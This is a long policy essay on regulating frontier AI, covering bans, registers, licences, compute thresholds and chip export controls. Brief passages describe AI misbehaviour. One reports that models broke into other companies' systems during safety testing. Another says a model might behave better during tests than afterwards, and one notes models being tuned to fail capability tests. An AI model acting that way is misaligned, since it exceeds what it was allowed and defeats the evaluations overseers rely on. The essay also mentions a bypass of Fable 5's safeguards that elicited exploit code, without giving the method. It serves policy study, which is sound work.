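In the week before the EU's ban on AI nudification tools took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Belgium had chosen a telecoms regulator and set aside money, but its parliament had not yet voted on the necessary law. The EU had first responded to Grok under a different law. The Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, according to Help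 Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It already had staff and powers under that act, so it didn't need to wait for a ban.

### Banning the most powerful AI

Some proposals would ban building certain AI systems. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The leading laboratories did not stop. In October 2025 the institute organized a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it.

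The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that such AI could cause human extinction, drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The treaty would also require monitoring of somewhat smaller runs.

Supporters can argue that a ban based on a numerical limit is enforceable because a regulator would not have to decide whether a company's safety plan is good enough. Few companies would need monitoring, since only a few can afford the huge data centres and power that frontier training takes. Supporters can also argue that a ban is better than a tax, which would let the developer with the most to gain go ahead even if it was wrong about the danger. No fine or lawsuit could repair the damage if the resulting system escaped human control. Existing models could stay in use, so people would keep the benefits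 they already have.

Opponents reply that superintelligence has no agreed definition. A law could define it by what it can do, but officials would then learn of a breach only after somebody had built it. A limit on training compute can apply beforehand, but it would have to keep falling as smaller models became more capable, and each reduction would restrict more companies and more harmless research. During a temporary pause, developers could keep buying chips and improving their methods, then make a sudden jump in capability when it ended.

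Foreign and secret training are more serious obstacles than defining what is banned, at least for a single country. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese. The EU can keep a model off the European market, but it can't send inspectors into a Californian data centre without American consent. Uuk cites *Financial Times* reporting that the EU had so far failed to persuade President Trump to join a global AI pact and was trying again after his party lost both chambers of Congress in November 2026. A national ban could also move the work to less careful developers, as Prohibition did with alcohol, although a secret frontier data centre is far harder to build than a secret brewery.

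The benefits at stake are also much larger than those of CFCs, and nothing obvious replaces them. More capable models might speed up medical research or raise productivity, and governments want them for defence. On Becker and colleagues' reasoning, such strong demand makes a ban expensive and encourages evasion, so the ban has to prevent a very large harm to be justified. People who think superintelligence has a one in ten chance of killing everyone will easily conclude that it does, while those who put the chance at one in a million may not. Much of the argument over a ban is about that probability, and better enforcement wouldn't settle it.

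### What inspectors would have to check

AI training leaves no trace in the air that monitors could detect. Satellites can spot a large data centre, and its electricity use shows roughly how heavily it is being used, but neither reveals whether the chips are training a new model or answering users' questions. Inspectors would need chip tracking to locate large groups of AI chips, and access to the sites to check what the chips have been doing. They would also need operating logs that the company can't secretly edit, and technical staff who can recognise a long training run split into several short ones. Since a developer might still hide a site, they would need protected whistleblowers and help from intelligence agencies too.

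A lower limit on training compute would give inspectors more places to check. An H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs around 10^15 operations a second at the precision typical of training. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, a hundred of these chips, which fit in an ordinary server room, would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over nine months. A limit at the size of the largest training runs would involve far fewer sites, but it would leave less room for error if smaller runs turned out to be dangerous.

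The International Atomic Energy Agency checks more than a thousand nuclear facilities with a few hundred inspectors, which suggests that an AI ban could also be enforced with a manageable number. The agency's job is easier because uranium and plutonium are physical materials that inspectors can weigh, seal and count, and because countries accepted its visits by treaty. The EU has not secured similar acceptance of inspections even from companies that sell there, as the signers of the November 2026 open letter complained. The signers also backed a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

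A small state that hosts no frontier training could join a treaty of this kind with very few inspectors. Many countries without a CFC plant joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol in a similar position, and they helped mainly by refusing to trade CFCs with countries that stayed outside it.

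## Should AI regulation begin with registration or with a licence?

Governments that do not want to ban frontier AI must decide whether developers should only have to tell officials about a new model or should need permission to release it. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues for registration because a state cannot govern what it does not know about. States mapped land to tax it, for example, and gave people fixed surnames to help officials tell them apart. American companies must register medical devices, pesticides and share offerings with federal agencies, but when Hadfield wrote, no such duty existed for AI models.

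Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, thinks AI is unusually hard for a state to examine. A regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, or read a patent to learn how a machine works. But a frontier model costs tens of millions of dollars to train, its developer usually keeps it on its own computers, and the people who know most about it have promised to keep company secrets. Leading scientists disagree about whether such models threaten humanity, and governments have little evidence of their own. Registration would give governments some evidence without requiring them to settle that dispute first.

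### What a register would hold

Hadfield first proposed a national register in July 2023, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Developers would have to register their most advanced models before deploying them in the country. They would report how much compute and data they used for training, where the data came from, and how many parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) the model has, along with the tests they had run and what they knew about the model's capabilities and risks. They would not have to run any particular test or meet any standard. Only the government would see the entries, as with tax returns, and it could penalize developers for incomplete or fraudulent ones.

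Under Hadfield's proposal, customers would do much of the enforcement, because a business that bought access to an unregistered model would face a penalty. Employers already face penalties if they don't check that a new employee may legally work, and banks if they don't check that a business is properly registered. If an unregistered developer sells to 50 businesses, and each independently has a 5% chance of checking, there is a 92% chance that at least one will check. An office that inspected one developer in twenty would have a 5% chance of finding that developer. The duty on customers also helps with foreign developers, who would lose sales even if officials could not fine them.

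The same duty lets the state stop a model, because businesses have to stop using it if officials suspend its registration. Hadfield suggests that software could check the register each time a customer's system calls the model. The register would need expert staff, though fewer than a licensing office would. Hadfield wants these officials to study the entries and, if the evidence shows that a regulator is needed, become the core of it.

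Hadfield proposes another register, this one for AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent might sign contracts or hire people, and anyone it harmed would need to know whom to sue. Companies already solve this problem by naming a person and an address to receive court papers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes also attaching machine-readable legal limits to each registered agent, and software would check those limits whenever the agent acted. An agent register could have millions of entries, so officials could not read them as they might read the entries for a few dozen frontier models. It would work more like a company register, which courts and customers consult as needed.

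### Where a register could fail

Cuéllar also helped write the Stanford essay by Guha and colleagues, which raises most of the objections to registration. Limiting the register to the most advanced models deals with their concern about volume, but a dangerous smaller model could still stay off it. Hadfield replies that the threshold should mark where the government's knowledge runs out, not where danger begins, and that officials should expect to move it. That is a reasonable answer for a register, which is meant to inform officials, but it would be a poor one for a licence, which has to stop dangerous models.

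Other ways of choosing which models to cover also have problems. One American proposal would have covered any model that scored at least 1300 on the SAT, a college admission exam. Guha and colleagues point out that a developer could adjust a model to fail such a test while keeping its abilities. A model might also score well because its training data contained the answers. Registers based on use, such as the EU's database of high-risk systems, have to separate AI from older software, and the boundary is unclear for programs that help doctors make decisions.

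Developers can also design products to fall just outside a rule. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia made a slower version that stayed below the limit. Guha and colleagues note that such avoidance sometimes achieves the regulator's goal, since a weaker product may be less dangerous.

Officials may also need an in-depth audit to spot a false entry, such as one about a model's training data, and a new office may have neither the staff nor the legal power to do one.

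### What Europe found in its chemical files

The EU has tested registration on a far larger scale than any AI register would need. Its main chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007 and requires companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its hazards. By the last of the original deadlines, in 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances.

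The agency has three weeks to object to a new file, and if it doesn't, the company may go ahead. In that time it checks only that the file is complete, not that the data are sound. Software did this alone until 2016, when the agency added checks by staff because companies could satisfy the software without supplying useful information.

Closer checks found many deficient files. In 2018 the agency examined 286 and found important safety information missing from 211, or 74%. It had mostly chosen substances it was worried about, so the rate for all files was probably lower. But a 2015 German government study screened 1,932 files on chemicals sold in very large amounts and found that 58% failed at least one data requirement. A deficient file does not mean the chemical is dangerous. Companies often skipped an expensive test by arguing that a similar substance had already passed it, and officials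 rejected the argument.

The incentives explain much of this. The law originally required the agency to examine only 5% of files in detail. A company whose file failed usually got an order to supply the missing data, often with years to do it, and could keep selling the chemical in the meantime. In 2020 the EU raised the minimum share to 20%, and the European Commission proposed letting officials revoke the registrations of companies that did not comply.

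Even with these gaps, officials can learn from REACH registrations who sells each chemical and in roughly what quantity. A register limited to frontier AI models would be small enough for an office of five people to read every entry. But the office could not easily repeat the Chemicals Agency's detailed checks, because the evidence is on the developers' servers. It would have to rely more on penalties for false entries and on developers' employees to report them.

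### China's filings

Hadfield describes China as registering algorithms and chatbots, but in the same article she refers to a Chinese standard for licensing AI models. Both descriptions are partly right because China runs two systems.

Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. In 2023 China extended the duty to tools that generate or alter images, audio and video, and the list now has thousands of entries. Gao and colleagues noted that companies must also assess their own security. But companies can file after launch, so this is mainly registration.

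Chatbots and similar services for the public must go through a stricter process. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed it, 238 of them that year. Another 105 applications, built on models that had already passed, needed only a simpler registration with a local office. Full filings had reached 439 by mid-2025.

A technical standard from 2024 sets out what the company must test first. It covers 31 risks, from content that threatens state power to discrimination and breach of privacy. The company checks a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. It then asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and may refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

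Officials then run their own tests. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that they put large batches of questions to the models, many about politically sensitive subjects, and that the process could take months. A company can't open its service to the public until it passes, so this is effectively a licence. Private firms help enforce it. In August 2023, as the rules took effect, Apple removed many chatbots from its Chinese app store. Hadfield proposes a similar role for customers, who would refuse unregistered models.

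The test itself need not take many people, and a small state could staff it. Reading 1,000 answers from each of the 238 services filed in 2024, at one minute per answer, would have taken about 4,000 hours, or two people for a year. But the method suits harms that a reader can recognize in the answer, such as a slur or, for China's purposes, a banned political opinion. Finding out whether a model could help a skilled attacker break into a power company might take specialists weeks, and a model that passed the question test could still be able to help. Companies can also train a model on questions like those in the test.

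### Licensing frontier models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023), which Hadfield co-wrote, was the best-known early proposal for licensing in the West, and it combined licensing with registration. It began with three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and a model can spread quickly once somebody publishes or steals it. It recommended safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials could see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards. Enforcement could range from voluntary commitments to a licence for releasing, or even training, the most dangerous models.

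Supporters of licensing often point to the FDA, but Carpenter and Ezell argue that its approval system fits frontier AI badly in several ways.

One difficulty in licensing AI models the way drugs are licensed is defining the product. Every tablet of a drug contains the same molecule, so reports from thousands of patients are evidence about one product. An AI model can exist in many versions because customers keep changing it after release, so a regulator could not easily tell whether an accident with one version is evidence about the others. A customer that changes the model may also know too little about how it works to test it properly.

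The risks of AI are also harder to measure than those of drugs. Drug reviewers know that many drugs damage the liver, and they have tests and statistics for it. Nobody can yet assign reliable probabilities to the worst harms from AI, and there may be harms nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI safety tests with the stress tests that American regulators ran on financial firms before 2008. Those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices, so they gave little warning of the crisis. An advanced model might also behave better during a test than afterwards.

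Harms from AI can also spread in ways that harms from drugs usually don't. A drug that fails its trials stays off the market, but somebody can steal an unreleased model, so the danger can begin before the developer applies for approval. Some proposals would therefore require permission for large training runs or data centres. A model from a country with weak rules can also hurt people elsewhere, so one country's refusal to approve a model protects its citizens less than refusing to approve a drug would.

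Even the FDA has trouble making companies keep their promises after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had agreed to do. A regulator that licenses AI models on condition of further testing would therefore need staff to make sure companies do the tests and report the results.

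Carpenter and Ezell would keep licensing as a possibility for AI while regulators learn from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports, which could show what harms occur and how to measure them. American drug law moved from lighter rules to approval over most of a century. Carpenter and Ezell accept the serious objection that a severe enough harm could leave no chance to apply what regulators had learned.

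The choice between registration and licensing is hardest for a regulator with few staff. Registration lets it gather information with few resources, but the information may come too late. Licensing requires decisions that even the largest agencies don't yet know how to make well, and a small regulator may end up approving whatever looks normal.

### What the United States did in 2026

The United States rejected licensing in June 2026, and within two weeks it had forced a frontier model off the market. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model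 for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. This limits how agencies can use that section but does not affect their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the US government sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from using either version, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's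 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that it arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not explain the security concern in detail. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both versions down for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. If Anthropic is right, the order withdrew a popular product without removing the ability that worried officials.

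Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

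Details of the voluntary review came out only through the press. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the version officials showed to companies in early August covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. It excludes open models, whose weights (trained parameters) anyone can download and use to run the model. Officials from several agencies do the reviews, with no single office in charge. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The government also told CAISI, the federal testing centre, to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible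 Time*.

### A licence without a rulebook?

The Cato Institute called the result "a licensing system in disguise". It opposes drug-style approval for AI but thinks this is in some ways worse, because a proper licensing law would at least come with public standards, written reasons and a right of appeal. The Next Web similarly objected that companies cannot evaluate or challenge the secret tests and thresholds. Critics also warned that the secrecy could let Washington quietly decide which companies get a head start (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), a complaint that smaller developers share.

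Cato also argues that companies that decline the voluntary tests are likely to face retaliation. The Fable case is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic says it had worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test the model's safeguards. Cooperating didn't protect the company from a sudden order, however. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a transparent process based on technical facts.

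The government's case for voluntary review rests on speed and competition. In the order, Trump says that the United States leads in AI partly because it refuses to burden developers with regulation, but he also accepts that advanced models raise new security problems. He had dropped an earlier draft on 21 May over fears that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). A voluntary review lets security agencies look at a model early without a new law or agency, and most models never go through it. Officials who hear that somebody has got past a model's safeguards may also have good reason to stop the model before they investigate.

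Keeping the hacking tests secret is also defensible, since developers could otherwise train their models to do badly on them, and attackers could learn what the NSA looks for. But this does not justify hiding who has to be reviewed, who decides or how a company can object, because the government could publish all of that without revealing any test questions.

The American approach is attractive for a state with few regulators because it borrows experts from existing agencies, but most countries could not copy it. The June order worked because the developer was American and had to obey, and few governments have an agency like the NSA that can judge a model's hacking ability.

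### When the model is already out

Under either registration or licensing, a regulator may discover a danger only after a model is released. Its options then depend mostly on whether the developer still controls the model.

| | Register checked by customers | Licence to release | American approach in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before release | Read the developer's entry | Decide whether the model is safe enough | Test hacking ability, if the developer agrees |
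| If officials fall behind | The model goes on sale | The model waits, or goes out by default | The developer can still release it |
| Danger found in a model on the developer's servers | Suspend the entry, so businesses must stop using it | Revoke the licence | Order the developer to restrict access |
| Danger found in a model people have downloaded | Law-abiding businesses stop, others carry on | Little, unless officials refused the licence in time | Review does not cover open models |

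When a developer runs a model on its own servers, the state can act quickly under any of these systems. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 within hours of receiving a letter, although the United States had neither a register nor a licensing law. The government needed the legal power to give the order and a company that would obey it. A register would help a smaller country that has no power over the developer, because the country could at least tell its own businesses to stop using the model.

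Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied to their own computers. Suspending its registration would stop some companies from using it, but not criminals. The case for requiring a licence before release is therefore much stronger for downloadable frontier models than for models that a developer can switch off. Few developers release downloadable frontier models, so a small office would receive few applications, but each would require a hard judgement about what the model can do. Refusing a licence would do little if a foreign developer published a similar model soon after.

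Neither a register nor a licence for release would cover harm that happens during development. Nolan reports that by early August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that one of their models had broken into another company's systems during safety testing. A licence for training might cover such cases, but officials would have to judge a model before it exists. A duty to report incidents, which Guha and colleagues would introduce first, would be far easier to run. The American framework has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

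## What can a compute threshold do for a small regulator?

Registers, licences and incident reports all need a rule for deciding which developers they cover. For frontier AI, lawmakers have mostly used training compute, which an official can estimate from a few numbers.

### Counting the operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a developer estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed, and the average share of that speed they achieved. Suppose a developer uses 20,000 chips for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), and each chip can do 10^15 operations a second but averages 35% of that. The total is about 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk (10^25) and half of California's threshold (10^26).

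A developer can also estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Training on one token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, takes around six operations for each of the model's parameters. A model with 600 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data would also need 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The two methods use different records, so an official can check one against the other.

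The EU total includes almost all computing that makes the model more capable, such as later fine-tuning. If a developer privately generates 100 practice examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computing for all 100. It can leave out safety tests and failed experiments. Estimates only have to be accurate to within 30%, so a developer that reports 0.8 × 10^25 could in good faith have used slightly more than 10^25.

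### Why the number is cheap to use

Officials can learn how much compute a model will use before it is trained. Developers have to reserve chips in advance, so the EU expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 floating-point operations. A small office can then plan its year around a few expected models.

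An official can also check most of the figures behind the number without the developer's help. Chip suppliers have invoices, manufacturers publish chip speeds, and cloud companies or electricity suppliers know how long the machines ran. The share of top speed that the chips reached is recorded only in the developer's logs, but an official may not need it. At full speed, the 20,000 chips in the example would do about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. To stay under the EU's threshold, the developer would have to use less than 6.4% of their speed, which would make little sense for chips worth several hundred million dollars. To pass California's threshold, it would have to use more than 64%, so officials there might need the logs.

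Nobody seems to routinely check the compute figures that developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that compute rules have relied on these figures, with no independent technical way to verify them. Officials could still ask for invoices, which an accountant can read. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, notes that a developer would also struggle to hide the largest data centres from satellites and grid monitors.

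A compute threshold also exempts almost everyone. The few companies able to do frontier training runs do them only once or twice a year, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, had listed 33 publicly disclosed models from twelve developers at or above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models had also reached that level, and the list has grown since.

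### The thresholds in law

The EU has two thresholds. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer then has to document the model and respect copyright. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk and adds the duties in the table. The other three laws use 10^26 FLOP. In California and New York, the strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. South Korea adds conditions about how advanced the model is and how seriously it could affect people.

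| Law | Threshold | Main extra duties | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents, make no false statements about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
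| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025, due to apply from January 2027 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, since January 2026 | 10^26 | Assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, report the results to the government | 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |

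California's maximum fine is less than an hour's sales for a company with €10 billion in annual turnover. It may be enough to make a company publish a document, since anyone can see when one is missing and the attorney general can sue again. It is much less likely to make a company delay a release.

Few models had passed 10^26 when these laws were written. Epoch AI's 2025 list includes only two models with estimates that high, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though it gives no figure for several other large models. Epoch's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. These figures count training runs, so several products built on one run count once.

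The EU amended much of the AI Act in 2026 but did not change its compute threshold, which was still 10^25 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page as of 27 July. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and it made a review of it one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update by April, even though experts and governments had asked for one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

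The US federal government no longer uses compute thresholds to choose which models to review. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Trump revoked it in January 2025, and his June 2026 order relies on the NSA's hacking test instead.

### Strong models below the threshold

Training compute is a proxy, like boiler size in Santiago's pollution market, and it misses some of what makes a model capable.

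As training methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later and 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. By then it would be under every threshold in the table, and many more companies could afford to build it.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. In January 2025 DeepSeek used it to build R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. A licence requirement for models above 10^25 FLOP would not have applied to it unless officials had made an exception.

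Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Under the EU's guidelines, the compute used to train the stronger model doesn't count. Suppose a company already has the 600-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. Generating a trillion tokens of text with it would take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a new 100-billion-parameter model on five trillion tokens, including that text, would take another 3 × 10^24. The total is 4.2 × 10^24, less than half the threshold, though the new model may have learned much of what the larger one can do. There is some reason for the exclusion, because counting the larger model's training could bring a tiny model for a phone under the strictest rules.

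Compute thresholds used to miss more of the compute spent after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that lawmakers had relied on more pretraining predictably producing better models. While it did, a regulator could tell who was about to make an advance by tracking chips and electricity. Reasoning models weakened that link because their developers improved them through further training and longer thinking. The Commission's guidelines, published later that year, closed part of the gap by counting compute used for fine-tuning and private synthetic data.

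The guidelines leave out compute spent after release, when people use the model. A model can work through a problem at length before answering, or try it many times and keep the best attempt. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that does much more computation per question.

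But each user then has to pay for that work, usually on a cloud company's machines. Ansari discusses proposals for cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and keep records, much as banks do. This would be harder than monitoring training runs, because officials would face huge numbers of small requests, and reading them would invade users' privacy. The records would also miss models that people run on their own computers.

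Developers could also spread training over many smaller sites. This wastes computing power but makes the run harder to detect, so Rahman recommends registering smaller clusters of chips.

### How well compute predicts capability

Many developers don't publish how much compute they used, so Epoch estimates it from test scores, using the link it has measured between compute and capability. To check the method, researchers hid the true figure for models that had one published and tried to recover it. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with errors plausibly ranging from 1.1 to 5. They put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, when the true figure was 0.79 × 10^25. That error would have wrongly placed the model above the EU's threshold.

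A regulator can tolerate an error of that size when models differ in compute by a factor of more than a hundred. It could be fairly confident that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is more capable than one trained with 10^24 at about the same time and by similar methods. But Epoch left older, less efficient models out of its comparison, and did not use the method for reasoning models because their scores also depend on how much compute they use to answer. So the evidence supports using compute as a rough guide to capability within one generation of similar models.

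Training compute is a worse guide to capability when comparing models from different generations. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, according to figures in Rahman's paper. Its estimate for Grok-3, released six months earlier, was 4.6 × 10^26, about seven times as much. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but if both estimates are right, it was below California's threshold and Grok-3 was above it.

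A model's risk also depends on more than its capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts the state's governor had asked for advice, notes that compute doesn't measure how a developer distributes a model or how many people use it. An AI company with 100 million users and a laboratory that never releases its model could report the same amount of compute.

### Moving the threshold

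One response is to keep the threshold but change it often. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends letting regulators revise thresholds quickly, and praises the EU for allowing the Commission to do so without a full vote in Parliament.

A compute threshold is hard to update because there are good reasons both to raise it and to lower it. Developers keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the computing power behind notable models had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or tenfold in roughly two years. A small office would want to raise the threshold to keep its workload manageable. But better training methods also let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

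Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If the aim is to watch whoever has the most advanced model, it should rise as the most advanced models use more compute. If the aim is to catch every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, it should fall as training gets cheaper, and the number of models above it will eventually overwhelm any office. Proposals for international agreements show little consensus on where to set the threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of them and found that only four set numbers, and those four would ban training above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

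### Thresholds on companies

A law can base its coverage on the developer instead of the model. California and New York partly do this with their $500 million revenue test, which spares universities and start-ups that rent a lot of computing for one project.

A revenue test alone would cover every large company that builds a chatbot, but it would probably have missed DeepSeek in early 2025. That year, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested in a piece for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that lawmakers could base coverage on how much a company spends on AI research and development. This would cover laboratories before they earn anything, as well as risks from a company's internal use of its models. But officials would have to decide which spending counts, and the figure could be hard to interpret if a company buys its computing from a parent or partner.

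*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considered generic thresholds for developers undesirable for now and advised against using compute alone. California's law only partly follows this advice, because its strictest duties apply to developers that meet both a compute threshold and a generic developer threshold. This keeps the list of covered developers short, but a developer can avoid those duties by staying below either threshold.

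### A filter for deciding whom to look at

The weaknesses of a compute threshold matter less if crossing it leads only to a closer look. The California report concludes that compute may work best as a cheap first filter, and Ansari accepts it as a way to identify models for further scrutiny. A developer wrongly included then loses little, but the filter may still miss models that need scrutiny, so officials need another way to add them.

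The EU's law works this way on paper. A developer whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk because it is less capable than the most advanced models. The developer must supply the evidence and obey the rules while the Commission decides. It can't win an exemption by arguing that safeguards make a capable model safe. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

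This arrangement puts most of the initial work on developers, which suits a small office, but an outdated threshold gradually shifts work back to the regulator. The Commission compares each model with the most advanced ones at the time, so as those improve, more developers above 10^25 will have a good case for leaving the list. If 30 of them apply, the 36-person unit that evaluates models will have to judge 30 technical files, most of them about models it has little reason to worry about. Raising the threshold would save that effort, but the office would need to spend some of the saved time looking for strong models below it. To add one to the list, officials would need evidence of what it can do, and running their own tests takes far more skill than counting chips.

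### Policing the chips

A developer that wants to hide a training run won't report it, so a regulator has to find the run by finding the chips. The United States has tried to control chips directly, and since October 2022 has required companies to get a licence from the Commerce Department to export the most powerful AI chips to China.

Export controls on chips are much harder to enforce than a threshold for a dozen known developers, because officials have to track small, valuable goods through dealers in many countries. In 2023 the US Commerce Department's export control bureau had one officer to cover Southeast Asia and Australia, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In 2025 the center estimated that smugglers had taken about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

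In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips with false shipping papers. Prosecutors said others in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. At about $30,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,300 chips. Running for 90 days at 35% of their top speed, they would do about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, enough to pass the EU's threshold. The same day, Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s, whose shipments investigators had spent months pursuing, to approved customers in China.

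One proposal, in the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, is to require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. A server at a known place could send a chip a message and time its signed reply. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy, but a bureau with one officer in the region could limit its visits to the owners of chips that answer late or not at all.

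Customers may not want chips that report their location. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking features. Nvidia publicly opposed building remote shut-off switches into chips, but later developed location software that customers can choose to install. A location check would miss a Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre, because those chips are where they should be. American export rules largely allowed such rentals in 2025.

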